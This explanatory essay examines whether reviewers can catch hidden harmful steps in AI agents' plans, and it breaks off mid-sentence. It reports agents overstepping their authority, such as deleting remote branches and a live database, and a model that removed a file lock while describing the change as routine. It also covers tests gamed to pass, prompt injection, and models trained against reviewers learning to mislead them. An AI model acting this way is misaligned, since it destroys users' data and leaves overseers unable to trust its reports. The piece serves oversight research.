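# Hidden harmful steps in multi-step plans, and whether a second reviewer can catch them

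## What is a hidden harmful step, and what would a reviewer need to know to see it?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer or through a robot by running commands, editing files, changing settings or moving objects. Before many agents act, a person or another program reviews the proposed action and approves or rejects it. This review protects the user only if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from useful ones, and some harmful actions look useful.

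*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such case from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing in a cloud account. Claude selected a role (a named bundle of permissions) that grants full administrative control at the root of the account, and an automated check blocked it. The article announces the product containing that check, so Anthropic was selecting a success. The role would presumably have let the user read the bills, and the task would have looked finished, but the holder could also have changed or destroyed anything else in the account. To object, a reviewer had to know what the role permits and compare that with the request.

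A *plan* is an ordered list of actions that a person or AI system, the *planner*, proposes to reach a goal. A *reviewer*, also a person or AI system, approves or rejects a plan or a single step before anyone carries it out. A *second reviewer* checks the same plan or step as a first reviewer, either before or after them. A *hidden harmful step* appears to serve the goal but causes serious harm that only someone who understands the step's consequences can recognize.

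By this definition, whether a step is hidden depends on the reviewer. A cloud engineer would probably question the administrator role, while an accountant waiting for the billing figures might well approve it. Counting the hidden harmful steps in a plan therefore requires first specifying who reviews it and what that reviewer can see.

### Four ways to miss the danger

Some dangers take expert knowledge to see. *MADRA* (2025), a paper on planning for household robots, compares an instruction to microwave a potato with one to microwave an egg in its shell, and classes the egg as an explosion hazard. The two instructions have the same form, and nothing in the wording or the kitchen indicates the danger, so the reviewer has to know already that steam builds up inside the shell. Most adults know this, but far fewer know the equivalent facts about cloud permissions or drug interactions, so plans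 in those areas need a reviewer who knows the field.

Expertise does not help when the danger depends on facts about the setting that the reviewer cannot see. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests household agents on actions that are safe or unsafe depending on the properties of the objects around them. For example, switching on a microwave is dangerous if there is a metal spoon in the bowl inside, and wiping a stove burner is dangerous if the burner is hot. A physicist who cannot see into the bowl is no more able to spot the danger than anyone else. The same problem occurs in software. A "push", which uploads code to a shared store, is routine if the store is private and a leak if it is public. The command can look the same in both cases, so Anthropic had to give its automated check information about the destination.

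A plan can also be dangerous only because of how its steps combine or the order they come in. In an example from *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a robot's plan is to turn on a stove burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Turning on a burner is ordinary, and so is putting napkins beside a stove that is off, but putting them there after the burner is on may start a fire. A reviewer who knows all about fire can still approve both steps by comparing each with a clear photograph of the kitchen taken before the plan begins, when the stove is off. To see the danger, the reviewer also needs to know how the previous step will have changed the kitchen.

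Finally, the danger can depend on what the user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. A reviewer could know exactly which branches would be deleted, and that nobody could restore them, and still not know whether to object, because that depends on what the user meant. Often the only way to find out is to ask. Anthropic's automated check has the same difficulty. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check recognised the danger but mistook something the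 user had said for consent.

Researchers call an action *overeager* when an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. An action is overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a place that the researchers listed beforehand as sensitive. The action need not cause harm. Deleting a worthless file that nobody mentioned is overeager, so a count of overeager actions is not a count of hidden harmful steps. The two overlap when the unauthorised action also does serious damage. In the paper's leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live service.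 Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

Stating in writing what the user has authorised appears to reduce overeager actions, though the size of the effect is unclear. Qu and colleagues prepared 76 pairs of scenarios that were identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. With Claude Code running on GLM-4.6, removing the passage raised the share of runs with an overeager action from 0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. These large increases came from a hand-picked set of sensitive scenarios. On a larger set, where the researchers varied several other features at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A reviewer could also use the passage to check the plan. Without it, both the planner and the reviewer have to guess what the user authorised.

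A single step can escape a reviewer in several of these ways at once. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

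To see the harm in that one command, a reviewer would have needed to know that nobody had asked for a deletion, that the volume held live data, and that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Railway's documentation described this backup arrangement, but PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had not known about it. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reprints a statement in which the agent said afterwards that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only. A language model's account of its own action, written on request, is weak evidence of what led to the action. The reviewer would also have needed to know how Railway handled deletions made through its programming interface. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that these took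 effect immediately, while a user who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A reviewer who knew only the dashboard would have judged the step reversible.

Railway later recovered the data. No reviewer checked the command before it ran on the volume, so the incident isn't evidence of how well a reviewer would have done.

### Why a planner proposes such a step

What hides a step from a reviewer is a separate matter from why the planner proposed it. On the second question, Anthropic lists four causes of a dangerous action by an agent:

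- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal and tries to serve it, but takes an initiative that the user would not approve, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistake: the agent misunderstands how far the effects of an action will reach. It treats a shared resource as a test resource, for example.
- Planted instructions, which the field calls prompt injection: someone has put text into a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the text redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
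- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. At the time of writing, Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice.

Planted instructions leave foreign text that a reviewer can look for. A misaligned model's written reasoning may also reveal the goal it is pursuing, unless the model conceals that reasoning. Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes leave no such evidence, because the model is pursuing the user's goal and its stated reason for the step is, as far as anyone can tell, the actual one. Anthropic writes that the action "looks like reasonable problem-solving". Since there is no bad intent to find in the plan, a reviewer must work out what the step will do.

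Asking the planner does not help much either. A planner that believes a volume holds test data will repeat that belief when a reviewer asks whether the deletion is safe. An overeager planner may have every fact right and be wrong only about permission. Its explanation can then make the harmful step harder to see. Lim and Neo (2026) give an example in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took real coding sessions, had a language model simulate how each would continue, and placed a locked file in the way of the task. In one run, the model GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection, removed it, and described each step as a routine repair of permissions. It never restored the lock or pointed out that a safeguard was gone. To a user reading the log, it would have looked as if the model was fixing a file. The wording does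 not prove deceit, and Lim and Neo do not claim that it does. They distinguish overeagerness from scheming, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's.

Lim and Neo's follow-up test gives some idea of how much of this behaviour comes from misreading. Without a written rule, the three models got around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. Two of the models stopped getting around the lock entirely, which fits the reading that they had mistaken it for a fault. The third, Kimi K3, still got around it in 13 of 100 runs, including one in which it had acknowledged the rule. So the same action can come from a mistake about the setting in one model and from something closer to disregard in another, and a reviewer who sees only the action cannot tell which.

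### Measuring a reviewer

Four rates describe a reviewer's performance and the material it reviews. Farag and colleagues gave language models 500 unsafe and 500 safe household actions, each with a description of the surroundings, and asked for a verdict on each. The counts below illustrate the four rates for one of those models, GPT-5-mini, and are calculated from its published rates.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
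|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps | 487 | 13 | 500 |
| Harmless steps | 80 | 420 | 500 |

The *catch rate*, or recall, is the share of harmful steps that the reviewer rejects, which in this test is 97.4% (487 of 500). The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful steps that the reviewer approves, which is 2.6% (13 of 500). The *false alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless steps that the reviewer rejects, which is 16% (80 of 500). The *base rate* is the share of all reviewed steps that are harmful, which is 50%. All four can also be calculated for whole plans instead of steps, but a rate for steps is not comparable with a rate for plans.

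A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer could catch every unsafe action by rejecting all actions. On the same test, Gemini-3-pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions and rejected 22.7% of the safe ones, while Llama-3.3-70B caught 72.2% and rejected 11.4%. The test conditions were also favourable. The prompt included a reminder about safety, and the description of the surroundings contained the facts that made each action safe or unsafe, so the models had to notice details such as the spoon in the bowl but did not have to search for them.

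What the other figures mean in practice depends on the base rate, the share of steps that are harmful. If GPT-5-mini kept the same catch and false alarm rates but reviewed 1,000 steps of which only 10 were harmful, it would catch nearly all 10 but also reject about 158 harmless ones. About one in 17 of its rejections would then be of a harmful step, compared with 487 of 567 in the test. Overall accuracy is misleading at this base rate, because GPT-5-mini would be right about 84% of the time, while a reviewer who approved every step without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

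Tests tend to use high base rates because researchers need enough harmful cases to count. Chen and colleagues balanced their test sets between safe and unsafe plans. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs by coding agents on harmless requests, but its scenarios were designed to elicit that behaviour, and the figure counts whole runs, which may each contain many steps. None of these works gives a comparable figure for everyday use. To test its automated check, Anthropic drew 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions but could assemble only 52 real overeager ones, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to record and label it. The number 52 reflects both how rare such cases are and how hard they are to collect, so it can't be used to calculate a base rate, though it suggests one far below 50%.

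## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Many proposals for supervising AI systems assume that checking work is easier than doing it. If that is true, a person can supervise a planner that plans better than they do, much as a football fan who could never play professionally can see which team is winning.

Jan Leike, who then led work at OpenAI on *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what people want), argued for this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He draws evidence from everyday life as well as computer science. Buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either, and employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike estimates that a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review (four reviewers spending three hours each).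 In an experiment there, separate committees reviewed the same papers and still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

Some of that agreement is chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both committees can overlook the same error. The experiment does support Leike's modest point that a few hours of reading give some information about months of work, but it did not measure how often reviewers miss a serious error.

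Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was reporting his impression of practical experience, and he describes the list of disagreements that includes this claim as mostly stated without argument.

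Leike himself names exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

Leike's other caveat matters more for plans. The fan and the phone buyer can watch or try what they are judging, but nobody can safely run code that might do damage before reviewing it. Leike leaves open whether checking is still easier in that case, and suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. A reviewer who must approve a plan before anyone carries it out usually can't test it first either.

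### Proving harm and ruling it out

The theory of computation has a formal version of the claim that checking is easier than making. *NP* is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a finished school timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable exists, however long it took to find. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check.

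But NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. A comment under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) reduces the claim that checking is easier to "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Whether reviewing a plan is such a problem depends on whether the reviewer has to prove that the plan contains a harmful step or that it contains none.

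A reviewer can prove that a plan is harmful with one example. For the kitchen plan from *PlanGuard*, the reviewer can give an explanation anyone can follow: the burner will be on when the robot puts the napkins beside it, so the napkins may catch fire. Proving that a plan is harmless generally takes more work, because the reviewer must rule out harm from every step, in every state the setting might be in, and from every combination of steps. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of any size, counting single steps, so a 20-step plan has 190 pairs and 1,048,575 combinations.

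Reviewers don't check a million combinations of steps, and they usually don't need to. If 15 of the 20 steps only display public web pages, the reviewer can set those aside and check the 31 combinations of the other five. But this works only if the reviewer knows what each step does. Each step is in about half of all the combinations, so a reviewer who wrongly sets one aside skips more than 500,000 of them.

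A reviewer can also refuse any plan that is too complicated to check. This is a good answer to the theoretical worry raised by Rice's theorem, which Leike mentions. The theorem implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever behave in a given way, but a reviewer doesn't have to accept every possible program. Refusing complicated plans does raise the false alarm rate.

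However, a reviewer who refuses anything confusing will still let a hidden harmful step through if the plan doesn't confuse them. The plan with the administrator role would look short and clear to the accountant.

A reviewer who checks each part separately can also judge every part correctly and still miss an error in how they fit together. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing safety research to AI agents, warns that people could combine individually correct results into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe.

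### A more capable reviewer can still miss what the planner knows

It would be reassuring if a sufficiently capable reviewer could always judge a less capable planner. Christiano has written about why this may fail, under the name *informed oversight*. A formal statement of the problem appears in *Informed oversight* (2016), by jessicat, and goes roughly as follows:

1. A planner, A, chooses a plan, *y*.
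2. A reviewer, B, who is more capable than A, gives the plan a score, B(*y*).
3. The plan's real value to the reviewer is U(*y*). B wants A to aim for a high U, but the only thing B can give A is the score.
4. This works if A cannot predict how B's score will differ from the real value. The plan that A expects to score best is then also the plan that A expects to be best.
5. It fails if A knows something about *y* that B does not. A may have worked it out while choosing the plan, and B may never have had the same thought despite being more capable.

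The article's first example is a Sudoku with many solutions. The task is to fill in some of the empty squares, and the entries are good if they belong to at least one complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and submits part of the solution. B, a better solver, soon finds a different complete solution that conflicts with A's entries. The conflict doesn't show that A's entries are bad, since they may belong to another solution. To find out, B would have to start from A's entries and search for a way to complete them, which could take too long on a very large grid. A didn't need to do this search because A started with a complete solution and left squares out.

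Checking the entries against one another is quicker, but it doesn't show whether the grid can be completed. Suppose a planner is filling in a four-by-four Sudoku, where every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The planner writes 1, 2 and 3 in the first three squares of the top row, and a 4 in the third row of the last column. No two entries break a rule, yet no number can go in the top right square, because 1, 2 and 3 are already in its row and 4 is already in its column. A person can see this immediately on a grid of 16 squares, but on a much larger grid, a contradiction could depend on dozens of entries, no two of which conflict.

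The Sudoku problem is easy to fix if A also submits the complete grid, because B can then quickly check that it obeys the rules and contains A's entries. But a comment beneath Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* points out that this fix does not work for another of the article's examples, in which B wants a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in the image data. Someone who finds a message can show it to B, but if A put no message in, A has nothing to show as proof. B cannot tell pictures with a message from pictures without one, and has to give them all the same score.

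Reviewing a plan for hidden harm is closer to the cat picture. A planner can show that a plan reaches its goal, but can't point to any single piece of evidence that the plan does nothing else. The comment concludes that the problem is how to bring out the arguments *against* an action. One proposal is to have AI systems debate each other in front of the reviewer.

Restricting how the planner works is sometimes an alternative to inspecting the result. In a simplified version of the cat problem, jessicat considers having A generate a string of characters in a provably random way, which would prevent A from hiding a pattern in it. She doubts that this extends to very different problems. Similarly, a coding agent can be given a credential that doesn't allow it to delete anything. This rules out one kind of harm before anyone reads the plan, but the agent then can't do tasks that require a deletion.

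B could also read A's reasoning along with the plan. jessicat objects that B would then have to understand something about how A thinks. This is less of an obstacle with current language models, which write much of their reasoning in ordinary language, provided that the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its plan. Reading the reasoning helps less against honest mistakes. At best, B might notice that A is guessing and look up the facts.

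### Plans that nobody can follow

In the cases so far, someone could in principle explain the danger to the reviewer. In a 2018 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described a case in which explanation fails. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they do not understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

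How much people lose by refusing depends partly on what everyone else does. Christiano says in the interview that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem. If people could opt out without losing anything, they could take as long as they liked to understand each design. But he adds that most people want a better life next year even without a competitor, so he guesses that perhaps a third of the problem would remain.

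He proposes making the reviewer more capable as the planner improves. In *iterated amplification*, a human first trains a weaker AI. As the AI improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, hoping that together they always remain more capable than the system they are training. But the Sudoku example shows that, besides being more capable overall, the team needs to know whatever the planner learned while choosing the plan.

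Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI's plan is powerful enough to save the world, humans cannot check that it is safe before carrying it out. He is writing about AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least as good as a human's, and about *pivotal acts*, which are actions large enough to remove the danger from other AGIs. He reasons that if humans already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it without the AI, so the AI's plan must rely on facts about the world that humans do not know. In his view, people who lack those facts cannot work out everything the plan will do.

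He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who receive the full design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have not discovered.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Wentworth's. If a thirteenth-century workshop could build the machine, anyone standing in front of it could check its main benefit by feeling the cold air, without understanding the physics. Its side effects would be much harder to check. In the 1930s manufacturers began using refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, which chemists did not work out until 1974. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives hydrogenated vegetable oil as another product whose faults appeared only after its release. A trial can show fairly quickly that a plan does what its planner promised, but ruling out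 other effects may take decades and requires knowing what to measure.

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also rejects the assumption that safety depends on a single pivotal act. He expects AI systems to be able to suggest ideas, notice problems and propose changes well before the systems become catastrophically dangerous. He expects early large projects to come from systems trained on smaller tasks, where the results arrive sooner. If he is right, reviewers will mostly check a long series of modest plans, with help from AI, and can learn from the failures. That would greatly weaken Yudkowsky's argument, though someone would still have to check the plans' combined effects.

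There is not yet much evidence to settle a dispute about plans that go beyond all human knowledge. Today's coding agents mostly propose plans that some human understands. For those plans, Yudkowsky's point applies to particular reviewers, such as the accountant looking at a cloud role, not to humanity as a whole.

### Faults that a reviewer does not think to look for

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people are good at checking even ordinary things. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he looks at the keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator in his home. If he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he writes, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults, because buyers don't take them into account. In the comments he gives the example of a chair, desk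 and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and finding out why takes some effort.

He expects the same trouble when people hand alignment research over to AI systems. The work they get will be good in the ways they know how to check, but may be bad in important ways they do not know about. He is confident enough of this to give "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being basically right, though he still thinks handing over most of the work has a significant chance of succeeding.

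Commenters on his post raise several good objections. One is that Christiano's claim was only a comparison, so a refrigerator with a hidden fault counts against it only if the buyer would find it easier to build a better refrigerator than to discover the fault. Another commenter reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular household products mostly turns up good points. Wentworth agrees that researching products in depth would test his view, but says it would take a lot of resources. So his evidence from his home is a prediction of what he would find, and other people with the same objects expect something different.

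Some people who replied to Wentworth accuse him of moving from "some important properties are hard to verify" to "most are" without justification. He answers that one such property is enough for his argument. If a system has a single property that is necessary for people's survival and hard to verify, nobody can safely rely on checking that system, however easy its other properties are to check.

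This answer seems right for hidden harmful steps. A reviewer who correctly approves 19 steps but misses the one that deletes the backups has not protected the user. Christiano's claim is about the relative effort of checking and planning, but the user's safety depends on the reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer might need only a hundredth of the planner's effort and still approve one in ten dangerous steps. Christiano's claim would then be true, but the review could still be too weak to rely on.

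The comparison matters when deciding whether to delegate at all. A user who won't let an agent set up cloud access has to do it themselves, and may choose the administrator role too. Using a competent planner with an imperfect check can therefore be safer than using no planner.

How well a check works also depends on the kind of work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and is most optimistic where experiments or formal methods can help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents are likely to make errors unlike human ones, so a reviewer who has learned where colleagues usually make mistakes may look in the wrong places. It also predicts that if developers optimise agents to produce work that reviewers accept, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least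 likely to catch.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Software is a good place to test these ideas because a reviewer can often run the code in isolation before anyone uses it. OpenAI trained a version of its coding model, Codex, to review proposed code changes, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

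Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is the fastest method, but the model often misses how a change affects the rest of the program. OpenAI tested GPT-5 both this way and with access to a project's entire code repository and the ability to run code. People judged the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With the extra access, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

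A reviewer rarely improves on both measures at once. Telling a reviewer to be stricter normally raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Here the model had more of the facts that make a change safe or dangerous, so it could better tell the two apart. Giving a reviewer more facts should also help with dangers that depend on the setting, such as whether a code repository is public. Those facts are harder to get for an action like deleting a live volume, which a reviewer can't try out unless someone has built a realistic copy.

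Running code also has limits as a check, because a model can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike's later and still optimistic account, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this habitually.

OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people stop using a tool that bothers them too often. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to report the findings with the highest expected benefit:

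P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a warning takes an hour, a false alarm wastes another hour, and the reviewer thinks the warning has a 10% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste five hours, the expected saving from raising it is 0.5 − 1 − 0.9 = −1.4 hours, so the reviewer should keep quiet. If the bug would waste 1,000 hours, the expected saving is 100 − 1 − 0.9 = 98.1 hours, so the reviewer should speak up even though the warning is probably wrong. The rule therefore works well for serious dangers when the reviewer recognises how serious they are. But if the reviewer mistakes a catastrophic step for a minor irregularity, it will say nothing under the same rule.

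In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by humans. The 46% and 53% measure how often people acted on a comment, which depends on whether the comment was correct, whether it mattered and whether the author took it seriously. They don't measure the share of bugs the reviewer caught, because they leave out any bugs it missed, including any in the 64% of AI-written changes that drew no comment.

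The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on AI-written code, or people may be less willing to revise code they did not write. OpenAI acknowledges that the two sets of changes differ in other ways, and concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. It tracks the comparison partly because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and the company wants to know whether the model learns to get around its own checks.

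A separate OpenAI experiment came closer to measuring a catch rate. It measured how many known problems in OpenAI's own code GPT-5.1-Codex found with different *thinking budgets*, which limit how much text the model may generate while it reasons. An earlier AI reviewer had pointed out these problems, and humans had confirmed them. Even when its budget was a small fraction of what the code writer had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. A bigger budget mostly improved its confidence judgements and reduced false alarms. This is fair evidence that checking can take less computation than making, at least for bugs of this kind.

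The advantage was smaller for code written by AI. At every budget, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and cutting the budget hurt its performance more on AI-written code. The results for AI-written code become more relevant as agents write more of the code in use.

Trębacz and colleagues point out that their test contains only problems humans had already identified. Suppose a codebase has 200 serious bugs, and people know about 100 of them. A reviewer that finds 80 of the known bugs and 10 of the others would score 80% on such a test, but its true catch rate would be 90 out of 200, or 45%. Nobody could calculate the true rate, because the other 90 bugs would still be unknown.

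Adding more known bugs would make the 80% more precise but would not bring it closer to 45%, because the known bugs are not a random sample of all bugs. An earlier AI reviewer noticed every one of them, and a human understood each well enough to confirm it, so the test over-represents problems that AI reviewers find and humans recognise. A hidden harmful step that both had missed would not be in the test. If a new reviewer did find one, the finding would not count until a human had worked out that the warning was correct.

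Researchers can partly avoid this by planting dangers, because they then know the right answers, but they can only plant dangers they have thought of. The other option is to wait and see what goes wrong. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that fewer of its accepted changes now need a follow-up bug fix. That evidence can include problems every reviewer missed, but only after they have caused enough trouble for someone to notice.

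## What happens when the planner is trained or selected to win approval?

A reviewer's catch rate, measured on one collection of plans, can become unreliable once someone uses the reviewer's scores to choose which plan to carry out or to train the planner. Both practices can favour the harmful plans that the reviewer misses.

### Picking the plan with the highest score

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 candidate plans for a task, and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewer rejects nine of the harmful plans and approves the tenth, along with all 990 harmless ones. Someone who picks an approved plan at random has a 1 in 991 chance of getting the harmful one. But suppose the reviewer also scores the plans, and the remaining harmful plan scores highest because it saves work by skipping a backup. Someone who picks the top-scoring plan will then get the harmful one, even though the reviewer still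 caught 90% of the harmful plans.

This result depends on the shortcut lifting the missed plan above all 990 harmless ones. If harm has no effect on the score, the top plan is no more likely to be harmful than a random one. If the harmful step makes a plan look worse, for example by adding pointless work, picking the top plan is safer than picking at random. If the scores follow a bell curve and the shortcut raises the harmful plan's expected score by one standard deviation, that plan comes top about 1.7% of the time, rising to about 41% with a three standard deviation increase.

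Some such advantage seems likely in practice, since precautions usually take time. An agent can read the bills at once if it takes the administrator role, but it may need several attempts to find a narrower one.

The number of candidates matters too. Suppose each plan has a 1% chance of being harmful, and any harmful plan that the reviewer misses outscores every harmless one. The chance that the top plan is harmful is then the chance that the reviewer missed at least one:

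| Candidate plans | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If 1,000 candidate plans include ten harmful ones on average, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful plans will miss one on average. The chance that at least one gets through is 63% rather than 100%, because sometimes the reviewer misses none. Generating ten times as many candidates cancels out the benefit of cutting the reviewer's miss rate to a tenth.

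One remedy is to settle for a fairly good plan. Someone who picks at random from the top tenth of the 991 approved plans gets the harmful one about 1% of the time, but the chosen plan is somewhat worse on average. This resembles *quantilization*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that it is hard to decide how good a plan needs to be.

Training a planner on the reviewer's scores has a similar effect to picking the top plan, because the planner learns to produce more plans like the ones that scored well. Suppose the planner makes ten kinds of harmful step equally often, and the reviewer recognises nine. Training makes those nine rarer and may make the tenth more common. The share of harmful steps the reviewer catches then falls from 90% towards zero, even though the reviewer has not got worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a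 weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

### Training language models to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to win approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People judge a model's answers, developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those judgements, and they then train the original model to get high scores from the reward model. Using a reward model is cheaper than paying people to judge every answer, but it can pick up the weaknesses in their judgement.

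In the first task, reading comprehension, Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, received a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

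In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The training reward for this task depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators in both tasks judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

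| Task and reward | Error rate, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The paper calls this the false positive rate because it counts "correct" as the positive verdict. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but the share that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one of the reading setups, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

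The evaluators were still trying, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

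A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on much of this. They read the training code and found that it cut off most of each passage before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right without being able to check them against the text. When the researchers reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

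Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. However, when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see the reward rise while accuracy fell. So the newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

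The programming result has held up better. The code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. That version includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Their paper mentioned neither choice.

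The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally let both models see the passage. They may be stronger evidence about reviewers who cannot see the relevant facts. An accountant who approves cloud permissions without knowing what they allow is in much the same position as the reward model, and training a planner on the accountant's approval would reward the planner for sounding reasonable.

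### Rewarding each step by the reviewer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method that does not need the reviewer to recognise the harm. They call it *MONA*, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *a* at step *i*, in situation *s*, that maximises

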